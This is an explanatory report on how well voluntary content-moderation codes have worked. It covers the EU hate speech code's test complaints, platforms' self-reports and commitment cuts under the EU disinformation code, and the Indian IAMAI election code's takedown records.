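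## The EU hate speech code: test complaints sent to platforms

Civil-society groups tested the EU's code on hate speech by reporting posts to social networks, then recording how fast each company responded and whether it removed the post. They did this seven times between 2016 and 2022 and sent about 23,000 reports in all. Platforms removed a much larger share of the reported posts after the code's first year, but the official figures make their performance look somewhat better and steadier than it was.

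### A promise to review, not to remove

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the *Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* with the European Commission in May 2016. Two months earlier, after the terrorist attacks in Brussels, EU ministers had said that the Commission would develop such a code by June. The companies promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech in less than 24 hours and to remove the content "if necessary". A valid report is precise and gives adequate grounds. EU law defines illegal hate speech as publicly inciting violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin.

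The code's main commitment is modest. Companies promise to review a majority of reported posts quickly, which could mean as few as 51%, and the code sets no target for removals. A company could therefore meet this commitment without removing any of the reported posts.

The Commission helped negotiate the code's text and designed the tests, which is why Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, classes the code as co-regulation. The Commission could not fine a company for breaking the code, but it could threaten legislation. When the fourth set of results came out in 2019, Věra Jourová, the commissioner in charge, warned in remarks carried by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "we can always consider additional measures if efforts slow down".

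Eight more firms joined the code between 2018 and 2022, among them Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) reports that the signatories already had 96% of the European market for platforms that hate speech might affect. The tests covered fewer companies than had signed, and Microsoft, one of the four original signatories, received no reports in any of the seven rounds.

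### Seven rounds of reports

In each round, the groups had six or seven weeks to look for posts that they judged illegal under their own country's laws. They usually reported a post first through the button available to all users, then checked after 24 hours, 48 hours and a week whether the post was still up and whether the company had replied. If it was still up, some groups reported it again as "trusted reporters", a status that companies give to expert organisations along with a separate channel for complaints. The groups sent their records to the Commission, which published the totals. The Commission had borrowed much of the method from jugendschutz.net, a German organisation that had tested the same platforms for the German government earlier in 2016.

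The results below come from factsheets the Commission published each year from 2016 to 2022, starting with *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*.

| Test period | Reports | Posts removed | Reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2016 | 600 | 28.2% | 40% |
| Mar–May 2017 | 2,575 | 59.1% | 51.4% |
| Nov–Dec 2017 | 2,982 | 70% | 81.7% |
| Nov–Dec 2018 | 4,392 | 71.7% | 88.9% |
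| Nov–Dec 2019 | 4,364 | 71% | 90.4% |
| Mar–Apr 2021 | 4,543 | 62.5% | 81% |
| Mar–May 2022 | 3,634 | 63.6% | 64.4% |

The first figure for removals is slightly too low because 44 of the 600 reports went to companies that had not signed the code. Without those reports, the figure would be about 30%. Removal rates also differed widely between companies, which the averages don't show. Facebook's rate rose from 28.3% in 2016 to 87.6% in 2019, then fell to 69.1% in 2022. Twitter removed fewer than half of the reported posts in every round.

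The Commission headed its 2019 factsheet "Fourth evaluation confirms self-regulation works". Three years later, it correctly noted that companies were still "on target" because they had reviewed more than half of the reports within a day. But companies meet that target whether they review 90% or 64% of reports in that time, so it is a poor measure of how well they are doing.

### Germany's law as a rival explanation

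The sharpest rise, in late 2016 and 2017, came while Germany was preparing its Network Enforcement Act. The law, passed in June 2017, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. This requirement took full effect in January 2018, after the third round of tests had ended, but companies had known for months that it was coming and might have hired more moderators because of it.

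The Commission's figures for individual countries are rough evidence that companies weren't responding only to the German law. Between the first two rounds, the removal rate rose from 52% to 80.1% in Germany, but it rose more in Italy, from 3.6% to 81.7%, and in Austria, from 11.4% to 76.1%. A change of reporters can't explain the Italian figures, because the same Italian public body sent the reports in both rounds.

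This makes it unlikely that the German law explains the whole rise, but it doesn't rule out a large influence. Austrian posts are mostly in German, so the same moderators may have handled them. A company might also have found it simpler to improve its system everywhere, as Google did with its cookie banner after a penalty in France. The code and the law put pressure on the same few companies at the same time, and because the code applied in all the countries, comparing them can't fully separate the two effects.

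### What the 24-hour figure counts

Outsiders can't see when a moderator looks at a post. The groups instead record when the company acts on the post or replies to the report, according to the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which co-ordinates many of them. If a company reviews a post, leaves it up and doesn't reply, the groups have nothing to record.

The Commission seems to have left reports that got no reaction out of its timing figures. In 2021 YouTube removed 58.8% of the reported posts and replied to 7.3% of the reports, so the groups could have seen a reaction to at most 66% of them. Yet the factsheet lists YouTube as assessing 88.8% within 24 hours. From the second round onwards, the Commission's time categories add up to 100%, with no category for reports that got no reaction, and in 2017 it described the previous year's 40% as a share of "all responses". The figures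 therefore probably show how quickly companies responded when they did respond. If so, YouTube visibly dealt with no more than 59% of all reports within a day.

### Companies that knew a test was coming

The Commission did not tell companies the exact dates of a test, but gave them a rough period. Several groups told Michalon that platforms could also spot the unusual pattern of reports. One participant said of the companies' moderation departments that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the tests. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew when a test was under way, but denied that this changed how they treated posts.

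To check, the groups ran their own tests outside the official periods. In May and June 2019, INACH and its partners reported 432 posts and found that the platforms removed or restricted 70.6%, almost the same as the 71.7% in the previous official round. But YouTube's rate was 17.6 percentage points lower than in that round. The platforms had removed only 59% after reports from ordinary users, before any trusted reporter intervened. INACH (2022) again found removal rates similar to the official ones, in a small test of 269 posts that began ten days after the seventh round ended.

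The difference was clearer for speed. Michalon compared official and unofficial tests run by one set of groups between 2018 and 2020, and found that platforms nearly always removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during the official ones. The Commission acknowledged in 2020, in a statement published by EU Neighbours, that separate tests at other times "showed divergences in performance". Companies probably acted faster during the official rounds, but there is less evidence that they removed many posts they would otherwise have left up.

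An earlier EU code for social networks included promises that were harder to keep just for a test, because they covered default settings, which anyone can check all year. Moderation is easier to improve temporarily, since a company can put extra moderators on duty for six weeks. Under the Safer Social Networking Principles of 2009, companies including Facebook, MySpace and Bebo undertook to protect users under 18, and the Commission had independent researchers test the sites. According to results the Commission announced in 2010, 40% of the companies showed under-18s' profiles only to their friends by default, and only a third answered reports asking for help. In 2011, only Bebo and MySpace, out of 14 sites tested, limited minors' profiles to approved contacts by default.

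### Why the figures fell

Removal rates also depend on who sends the reports and which posts they choose. In the 2019 round, one Lithuanian gay-rights group sent 1,002 of the 4,364 reports, and platforms removed 94.1% of the posts it reported. Without that group, the removal rate would have been about 70% in 2018, about 64% in 2019 (instead of 71%) and just over 60% in 2021. The decline therefore probably started a year earlier than the published averages suggest, and was more gradual.

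Results for a single country could change sharply between rounds. In Hungary, where the same organisation sent about 100 reports in each round, platforms removed 95% of the posts in 2019 and 36.1% in 2021. Either the organisation reported very different posts or the platforms became much less strict in Hungarian, and the factsheets don't give enough detail to tell which.

The choice of posts is a weaker explanation for the slower reviews in 2022, because every platform with enough reports to measure, except TikTok, was slower than the year before. Another possible explanation, based on the theory of regulatory threat, is that companies had less reason to review posts quickly after the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a binding law for online platforms, in December 2020. By then, good results under the code could no longer do much to prevent the law. The timing fits, but the Commission's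 factsheets don't include the companies' reasons for slowing down.

### Who decides what is illegal

Digital-rights groups objected to the code from the start because they had been left out of the negotiations and thought it failed to protect free speech (Fortune, 2016). Under the code, a company checks a reported post against its own rules first and against national law only "where necessary". A private firm therefore decides within a day whether a post stays up, often without considering the law, and the person who wrote it gets no hearing before a judge. In *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*, a paper for a transatlantic working group on content moderation, Bukovská (2019) examined the code's implications for freedom of expression, including its legal basis.

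The groups' judgement that a post is illegal isn't conclusive either. In the 2019 round, a third of the reports concerned sexual orientation, which is not in the EU definition that the code uses, although national laws may cover it. Companies also disputed some reports, and in 2022 Facebook disagreed with 15.5% of those it received. Even if Facebook was right every time, those disputes would explain only about half of the 30.9% of reported posts that it left online.

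The Commission answered that a removal rate of about 72%, rather than 100%, was satisfactory because some of the reported posts might be legal, and companies should remove only illegal ones. It also noted that in 2018 platforms removed 85.5% of posts calling for murder or violence but only 58.5% of those that used insulting words or pictures about a group, and took the difference as a sign of careful review. According to EUbusiness, a news site, the Commission concluded that faster removal was not leading companies to remove too much.

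The difference in removal rates between violent and insulting posts suggests that moderators were not simply deleting whatever the groups reported. But the tests can't show whether companies removed too much, because nobody reported a sample of lawful posts to see how many would be removed. Facebook's own figures give some idea of its mistakes. In the first quarter of 2019 it took down 4 million pieces of content as hate speech, received 1.1 million appeals and restored 130,000 items. These figures are worldwide and measure errors under Facebook's rules, not any country's law.

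The Commission's argument also weakened over time. By 2022 the platforms were removing 69.6% of the posts that called for murder or violence and 59.1% of the insulting ones. The gap between the two rates had narrowed mostly because the platforms were leaving more of the violent posts online, which does not suggest greater care for free speech.

### The revised code

The Commission held no official tests in 2023 or 2024, while it negotiated a new version of the code with the companies. One participant told Michalon that the Commission had not wanted to put "extra pressure" on the companies during the talks. The Commission paid for INACH to run unofficial tests instead, but again kept the groups out of the drafting.

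On 20 January 2025, the Commission endorsed the revised code under the Digital Services Act, so the largest platforms must have independent auditors check their compliance each year. The code has 12 signatories, whose main promise is still to review at least half of the test reports within 24 hours. The new text adds a way to settle disputes over whether a post is illegal. According to *Something Old, Something New*, it also allows reporters to be suspended if platforms dispute too many of their findings. That may discourage careless reports, but it also gives companies a way to pressure the people testing them.

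The first tests under the new code ran from early November to mid-December 2025, and only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube received relevant reports. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that the platforms kept their promise on speed, but that all except X disputed a significant share of the reports or classed them as errors, often because the reporter had used the wrong channel. Szczepanski's *Online Hate Moderation* (2026) puts the overall removal rate at 60.6%. The Commission warns against comparing the results with those of earlier rounds, because the method has changed.

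INACH (2026) published its own account of the same tests, without the data from two of the groups:

| Platform | Removed after an ordinary user's report | Visible response within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 61.6% | 76.9% |
| Facebook | 60.4% | 72.3% |
| X | about 53% | 55.0% |
| Instagram | 39.2% | 82.2% |
| YouTube | 26.9% | 19.9% |

By these figures, YouTube missed the 50% target by a wide margin. For 74% of their reports, the groups saw no sign that YouTube had made an assessment. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because YouTube may have reviewed many of those posts without replying, or the official count may exclude reports that it classed as errors. But if unanswered reports don't count against a company, the groups can't check its claim that it reviewed a post.

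INACH found most of the results considerably better than in its unofficial test the year before. In Malta, however, the platforms removed none of the reported texts or videos in Maltese, even though the testers had added translations to help moderators understand them.

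## The EU disinformation code: what platforms' own reports show

Most of the evidence about the EU's disinformation code comes from reports the platforms write about themselves, because the code has no equivalent of the test complaints that groups send under the hate speech code. Those reports have been incomplete from the start. In January 2025, shortly before the code gained legal weight, the platforms dropped almost a third of their commitments. Researchers had no usable measurements of how much disinformation the platforms carry until after that, so it is very hard to say whether the code ever reduced it.

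### From a 2018 promise to a legal benchmark

The European Commission initiated the code, and platforms and advertising associations signed the first version in 2018. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) note that reviewers complained that it was vague and had no measurable objectives or independent check on companies' claims.

The strengthened version of 2022 is much more detailed, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures on subjects such as keeping advertising money away from disinformation, labelling political adverts and helping fact-checkers. Companies choose which measures to sign up to, and for each one they fill in a template with written answers and often figures. Under Commitment 27, for example, platforms promised to help create and fund an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted sensitive data. They had to report how much they had paid and how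 many research projects had received data. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months.

On 13 February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the text as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective 1 July. Joining is still voluntary, as Torrente (2026) noted in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* when a French climate group signed that October. But the Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose, including to elections and public debate, and to take effective steps to reduce them, such as following a code.

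Democracy Reporting International, itself a signatory, explains how this works in practice in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. An independent auditor checks every year whether a platform has kept the commitments it chose, as under the revised hate speech code. If the auditor finds fault, the platform has a month to deal with the recommendations. A platform may stay out of the code or skip parts of it, but it must then show that its own measures work at least as well. Refusing without a valid explanation can count against it under the Act.

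Unlike the FTC, which needs a false claim, the Commission can act against a platform that promised nothing and left the risk alone.

### Grading the first full reports

The platforms' first reports under the 2022 code came out in early 2023 and totalled 859 pages. Mündges and Park organised a team of researchers to grade the reports measure by measure. Two people coded each part independently, and the lead authors settled their disagreements. The coders recorded whether written information or figures were missing, then scored each answer 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good).

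| Company | Measures with written information missing | Measures with figures missing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The coding was strict. An answer counted as missing information if it left out even one relevant point, and as missing figures if the method behind the figures was unsuitable, so "missing" often means incomplete. But some answers did not address the question. Asked about media literacy tools, Instagram described a campaign that told young people about privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote of its labels on fact-checked posts that "we know this program is working", with little evidence to support it.

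Twitter left many sections of its report empty and filled others with text that seemed to come straight from its website. An official quoted by EUbusiness was "disappointed" that Twitter's report lagged behind the others. The company, now called X, withdrew from the code in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk.

### Good reports and useful help

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, later evaluated the platforms' reports for January to June 2024. In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) describe how two reviewers for each service scored its report against a standard grid and checked the claims against outside sources where they could. To compare the reports with the experience of people the code is supposed to help, EDMO also asked 91 experts in 25 countries how well the platforms'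 efforts worked.

The reviewers covered eight commitments and rated compliance as follows:

| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy (17) | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Tools to identify disinformation (21) | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| Researchers' access to anonymised data (26) | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Arrangements for sharing sensitive data (27) | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
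| Co-operation with researchers (28) | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| Co-operation with fact-checkers (30) | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Use of fact-checks in the service (31) | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Information for fact-checkers (32) | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

Only four of the 32 ratings are high. Microsoft did worst, although Botan and Meyer say its results should be read in light of the particular risks of Bing and LinkedIn. EDMO warned that without stronger enforcement the code "risks remaining performative rather than impactful".

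The survey sometimes contradicted the grades. TikTok's report scored high on access to data, but the experts rated the company's help for researchers as poor. Desmarais reports in *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says* that researchers found TikTok's application process opaque, so a platform can evidently document a data programme well and still make it hard to use. Meta's report got only partial ratings for most of the research commitments, yet the experts called Meta's help for researchers excellent.

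*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) examines the answers of 41 fact-checkers from 21 EU countries to a February 2025 survey. This was probably the survey behind EDMO's findings, so the answers add detail to those findings more than they independently confirm them. The fact-checkers reported 50 agreements with platforms, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram. On average, they rated Meta and Google good or fair and TikTok poor or very poor, although only four agreements were with TikTok. Their most common complaint was that they rarely learned whether their work had led to a label or made a post less visible.

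Fact-checkers know which partnerships exist, though they are not neutral judges, since many of them depend on money from the platforms. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which represents them, reviewed several rounds of reports. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) describes an earlier Microsoft report that cited one agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times, as if a subscription to its fact-checks amounted to a fact-checking programme for most of Europe. After the network objected, Microsoft said in its next report that Bing had agreements with independent organisations but named none of them. YouTube once listed agreements with "EU-based" fact-checkers that covered Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia. This makes Google's high ratings for fact-checking look generous, at least for YouTube.

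### The cuts of January 2025

On 22 January 2025 the Commission published a list of the measures each platform was willing to carry into the new code. Democracy Reporting International compared it with the 2022 list for 11 services owned by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Counting each measure once for every service that signed up to it, the total fell from 845 in 2022 to 581 in 2025, a cut of 31%.

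| Section of the code | Average measures per service, 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Placement of adverts | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Help for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Monitoring of the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |
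| Transparency website | 14.0 | 12.3 | −12% |
| Permanent task force | 6.0 | 5.7 | −5% |

The 31% figure understates how far the platforms cut back, because it includes the last three rows, which cover administering the code itself. The platforms mostly kept those measures, which made up more than half of all that remained. Without them, the average service went from 44.5 measures to 24.8, a cut of 44%.

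Microsoft's three services each dropped more than half of their measures. Google Search, YouTube, Bing and LinkedIn dropped all their fact-checking promises. Every platform withdrew from Commitment 27, although EDMO had already begun work on the independent body. Facebook and Instagram cut only about 15% of their measures and kept nearly all their fact-checking promises, but Meta said it would keep reviewing whether they still applied. In an example of the free-rider problem, TikTok stated in its subscription form that it would keep its remaining fact-checking promises only if similar services did the same.

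The companies gave several reasons:

- Google, Microsoft and TikTok said that they did not allow political adverts, so measures on labelling them were irrelevant.
- Google said that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services, and that it had other tools to help users judge information.
- Bing argued that a search engine does not host users' content, and LinkedIn that fact-checking was out of proportion to its risks.
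- LinkedIn also cited "auditing challenges" and objected that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague.

A company that bans political adverts has nothing to label, but it still has to decide what counts as political and catch advertisers who break the ban. Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting round TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing its enforcement figures. LinkedIn's claim about proportionality is weaker still, because in its 2024 risk assessment the company had rated the risk from election misinformation and related problems as high and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its remedies.

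### Two ways to read the cuts

The less charitable reading is that companies drop promises once someone can hold them to account. The timing fits, because the platforms had kept these commitments on paper for more than two years and revised them just before audits were due to start. LinkedIn came close to saying this when it mentioned audits. EFCSN argues that YouTube's withdrawal would let it avoid an audit of promises it had never taken real steps to keep. YouTube had committed in 2022 to agreements with fact-checkers and fair payment for their work, but in September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told a committee of the US Congress that YouTube had not run a programme that selected and paid fact-checking partners.

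The companies may instead have dropped only what the law doesn't require. The Act obliges them to reduce the risk from disinformation but doesn't prescribe fact-checking. It also has its own rules on researchers' access to data, which may have made Commitment 27 seem redundant. A lawyer would reasonably advise a client not to accept voluntary duties on top of the legal ones. American companies made a similar choice about the FTC-approved programmes for children's privacy, which few of them joined.

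These readings are compatible because the legal duty is broad while the code's measures are specific. Democracy Reporting International sees this as a reason to keep the measures, since an auditor can check a figure on media literacy more easily than compliance with a general duty to be effective. The same specificity gives a company that expects to fall short a reason to leave the code.

The charitable reading would be more convincing if the platforms had replaced what they dropped with something equally good. Google's withdrawal document did not name its alternative tools. EFCSN found that one leading platform's risk assessment under the Act used the word "misinformation" 77 times in 2023 and once in 2025, in the title of an event. This does not suggest that the work simply moved from the code to the legal duty, although word counts are crude evidence because a company can change its vocabulary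 without changing its policy.

American politics complicates both readings. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before the Commission published the new lists, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, which was widely seen as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration. Other companies might have cut their European commitments that month even if the code had stayed voluntary. Facebook and Instagram also faced the same audits as YouTube but kept most of their commitments, which counts against the simplest version of the first reading.

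The effect of the cuts varied. YouTube's users probably lost little, because YouTube had done little to begin with. Google Search had kept its promise to some extent by showing fact-checks in a box in its results. In June 2025, Google announced that it would end that feature, saying that people did not use it much. Google's reports under the code show that the boxes had appeared about 120 million times every six months in the EU. That could still be low use for a search engine of its size, but EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026) notes that Google published no data to support its decision.

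### The reports since the cuts

The withdrawals have also left outsiders with less to examine. In their reports for the second half of 2024, Google Search and YouTube wrote "not subscribed" under fact-checking, although they were still subscribed to most of those measures during that period. EFCSN's assessment of the reports for January to June 2025 covered only Meta and TikTok.

It found Meta's programme the best in the industry, with partners in every EU country except Malta. Meta had labelled about 25 million pieces of content. Depending on the country, people abandoned between 53% and 66% of their attempts to share labelled posts after seeing the warning, compared with 46% on Facebook and 43% on Instagram a year earlier. But Meta reported identical rates for both services in each country, so it may have pooled their data. The rates also don't show how many people would have changed their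 minds without the warning. An academic study that EFCSN cites provides better evidence. It found that the programme reduced the reach of misinformation and led some users to delete their posts.

TikTok reported that users won 83.1% of appeals against video removals under its rules on elections and civic integrity. EFCSN asks whether the rules are too harsh or the first decisions too careless. Either way, the removal counts elsewhere in TikTok's reports may include many videos that should have stayed up.

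The first reports under the code's new legal status cover July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) announced their publication in March. It lists their contents, including chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections, but does not assess them. It calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for platforms that adhere to its commitments, which leaves unclear how much the code can require of platforms that dropped the relevant commitments.

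Meta has said it might revise its commitments under the code if it introduced Community Notes, a feature that lets users write and rate corrections. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported in September that the company had begun testing the feature in 16 Latin American countries.

The code has some value even when the reports are poor. For a time, the reports were the only source of figures on how many researchers applied for platforms' public data and how many succeeded. Torrente adds that for many civil-society groups the code is the only way to deal directly with the large platforms, and Democracy Reporting International says such contact has led platforms to make timely decisions.

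### Counting disinformation instead of activity

Even a complete and accurate report would not show that there was less disinformation, because most of the figures count what a platform did. TikTok removed more than 800,000 fake accounts in the third quarter of 2022, and according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta removed over 170,000 adverts in the first half of 2024 for breaking its misinformation policy. Such numbers rise when a platform gets better at finding disinformation or when there is more of it to find. The number of labelled posts on Instagram fell from 2.2 million to 880,000 between two reports, and Meta did not explain whether the fall was an improvement.

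The risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act requires have the same gap. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that this year's documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

Measuring how much disinformation people see requires taking a representative sample of what they see and checking how much of it is false. The company TrustLab tried this in a 2023 pilot, but collected too little data and ended up measuring how much disinformation people found when they searched for it. The fact-checking group Science Feedback and its partners did better in 2025. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

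The researchers asked each platform for a random sample of posts, which they believed the Act entitled them to. Only LinkedIn supplied one. For the rest they used search functions, outside tools and, for TikTok and YouTube, the platforms' data feeds to look for about 100 keywords in each language on health, migration, climate, national politics and the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 this produced about 3.3 million posts. They used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, then drew 500 for each platform in each country, giving a post with 100 times the views 100 times the chance of selection. Professional fact-checkers judged the results. The ranges below come from Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*:

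| Platform | False or misleading, spring 2025 | October 2025 (95% confidence interval) | Fact-checking promises after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% (22.6–27.5%) | Some kept, on conditions |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% (13.2–16.8%) | Mostly kept, under review |
| YouTube | 8.5% | 12% (10.6–13.9%) | Dropped |
| X | 11% | 11% (9.0–12.2%) | Left the code in 2023 |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% (6.5–9.2%) | Mostly kept, under review |
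| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% (0.5–1.5%) | Dropped |

These shares cover only widely viewed posts on contentious subjects, and half of the keywords often or mostly appear in misleading posts. The figures also depend on fact-checkers' judgement, and Science Feedback has signed the code and campaigns for its enforcement. Still, the two rounds gave similar results.

The table gives little reason to judge a platform by its commitments. LinkedIn had the least disinformation after halving its commitments, and TikTok had the most while keeping a fact-checking programme. LinkedIn would probably carry less disinformation than TikTok under any code, because people use it under their own names to look for work, so the comparison doesn't show that fact-checking fails. A fair test would follow the same platform from before it made a commitment until after it had kept or dropped that commitment. Both rounds took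 place after the January cuts, so they can't provide that test for the 2022 code. YouTube's share rose after it withdrew from fact-checking, but TikTok's share also rose.

The measurements are more useful for checking particular claims. Google reported that it prevented more than €13 million in advertising revenue from reaching disinformation actors in the EU in one quarter of 2022. Three years later, Science Feedback found that 81% of eligible YouTube channels with a record of spreading misinformation appeared to be earning money, compared with 90% of credible channels. It inferred this from public signs because no platform would share its payment records. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but across the six platforms only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation in the sample carried a visible label.

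The European Media and Information Fund, to which Google had committed €25 million, paid for these measurements. According to EFCSN, Google will not renew that commitment.

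## Indian trade-body codes: complaint and takedown records

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), the trade body for the country's internet companies, wrote one code for social networks during elections and three for video-streaming services. The Advertising Standards Council of India, set up by the advertising industry, wrote rules for influencers, who promote products online. Much of the evidence on these codes comes from records of complaints and removals, which leave out breaches that nobody reported.

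### An election code written in the middle of a campaign

Indian law bans campaigning in each area during the silence period, the 48 hours before polls close there. In 1996 Parliament extended the ban to election material shown on television or "similar apparatus", which left it unclear what social networks had to do. In 2018 the Election Commission set up a committee to settle the question.

SabrangIndia's *Election Commission Failed to Curb Fake News Online Before 2019 Lok Sabha* reports that in June 2018 the committee asked Facebook whether it could block election adverts during the silence period and collect figures on political spending. Facebook's representative said the company would consider it and suggested consulting IAMAI. IAMAI's president then proposed that the Commission report violations to the platforms through a priority channel, and the committee based its recommendations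 on that proposal.

The committee reported in January 2019, but the Commission did not meet the companies until 19 March, nine days after the official campaign rules had come into force. IAMAI presented its Voluntary Code of Ethics the next day. SabrangIndia says the code came entirely from the committee's recommendations, but several of them had become weaker:

| Subject | What the committee recommended | What the code says |
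|---|---|---|
| Adverts without official approval | Platforms should not host them | Advertisers can submit their certificates, and platforms act on uncertified adverts that the Commission reports |
| Advert archive | A repository showing each advert's sponsor, cost and reach | Platforms will help make paid political adverts transparent, for instance with their existing labels |
| Reports to the Commission | Platforms should send them | Platforms give an update if the Commission makes a valid request through IAMAI |
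| Monitoring | IAMAI should check violations and how promptly platforms act | IAMAI will "coordinate" with its members |

According to SCC Online, the Chief Election Commissioner praised some companies for keeping a repository with these details. But the official text, the Press Information Bureau's *Voluntary Code of Ethics* (2019), does not require them to do so.

The code's most precise commitment is that platforms will have the Commission's valid legal orders about breaches of the silence period "acknowledged and/or processed within 3 hours". A company can therefore meet the deadline just by acknowledging an order, much as companies under the EU hate speech code can meet their main target without removing anything.

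### Facebook's account of the negotiations

A Facebook memo leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen gives the company's reasons for signing the code, which researchers usually have to guess from the timing. The Intersection's *How Facebook jumped without a hoop* reports that Facebook's goals for the election included preventing "any bad regulation or law for social media on election integrity". The company had made sure that IAMAI negotiated for the industry "so that no bad recommendation was made". According to the memo, the code also helped Facebook avoid an "onerous and prescriptive direction" from the Bombay High Court, which was hearing a case about campaigning on social media during the silence period.

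Facebook did not get everything it wanted. It had asked for up to 72 hours to remove content and the committee had proposed 24, but the Commission insisted on three. (The Intersection says that the final limit was two hours, but the code's text says three.)

The Election Commission of India presents the code as its own success. Its *Leap of Faith* says that the Commission "pitched" self-regulation to the companies and that the code was the result. When the platforms agreed in September 2019 to follow the code in all future elections, the Commission said that the original code had come from its "vigorous persuasion", according to Scroll.in.

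Both accounts can be true, since the Commission wanted something in place before voting began and the companies wanted it to be as mild as possible. One election official told The Intersection that changing the law would have taken too long. The industry usually makes this argument for codes, and it was a good one here because voting was due to start on 11 April.

It is less certain that the code prevented a law. A former official said the Commission had no power to make one, and staff writing a memo about their own work have a motive to exaggerate what they prevented. The court case was a more immediate threat, because a judge could have ordered platforms to block adverts during the silence period. The media scholar Sahana Udupa told The Intersection that the code was weak from the start because the companies had negotiated through an association instead of directly and had accepted no enforceable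 duty.

### The 909 posts removed in 2019

The Commission published the number of posts that platforms removed on its orders during the 2019 election. Scroll.in gives the total as 909, of which Facebook removed 650, Twitter 220, the Indian network ShareChat 31, YouTube five and WhatsApp three. Of the 650 Facebook posts, 482 were political messages during the silence period. The Commission classed only 43 posts as voter misinformation.

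These totals are a poor basis for ranking the platforms. WhatsApp's three removals probably reflect how little officials can see of private chats more than what people were sending. The categories were not very stable either. An earlier count in ThePrint listed 37 posts removed for breaking the Model Code of Conduct, the campaign rules for parties and candidates, but the final count listed two. The Commission had not yet worked out which parties the posts supported, so nobody could use the earlier figures to check whether it was treating the parties evenly.

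Removal counts are more useful alongside the number of pending complaints, which the Commission also gave in April, soon after voting began. According to Business Standard, Facebook had removed 500 posts and had eight complaints pending, while Twitter had removed two and had 39 pending. If those were all the complaints, Facebook had dealt with 98% of its total and Twitter with 5%. Some of Twitter's pending complaints may have been only hours old, and the company may have doubted that others were valid. Still, the backlog suggests that signatories to the same code responded very differently, a difference the final totals don't show.

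The three-hour limit also covers only the last step. In its training slides, *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024), the Election Commission of India tells local officials to report a violation to the state election office, which passes it to the Commission's staff, who then contact the platform. Officials must also supply an English translation of clips in regional languages. A post could therefore stay up for most of the silence period even if the platform answered every order within minutes.

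In The Christian Science Monitor's *India's Election Commission wrestles with fake information*, one critic at the time called the process "ludicrously slow", while the business director of a social media analytics firm considered the code a novel and useful step. The critic was describing a system in which the Commission sent requests through IAMAI, although the code also provided for a direct channel.

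### What researchers found in 2024

By the 2024 general election, the code had covered every national and state election for several years. In *Analysing digital ad campaigns during the silence period of the first phase*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for the adverts themselves instead of counting removals. According to the figures reprinted by WebJosh, the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) ran 60,500 adverts on Google and 6,808 on Meta's platforms between 17 and 19 April. The opposition Congress party ran 1,882 on Google and 114 on Meta's platforms.

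Most of these adverts may have been legal, since India votes in phases and only part of the country was voting on 19 April. The researchers therefore took a random sample of 250 Google adverts from each party and found that 64 of the BJP's and 32 of Congress's targeted states or constituencies voting in the first phase. If the BJP's sample was representative, the party ran roughly 15,000 such adverts on Google in three days. Some may have appeared on 17 April before the silence period began that evening, or reached parts of a state that were voting later. Even so, the estimate is far larger than the 73 political adverts the Commission counted among its silence-period removals in 2019, though online campaigning may have grown a great deal in the meantime.

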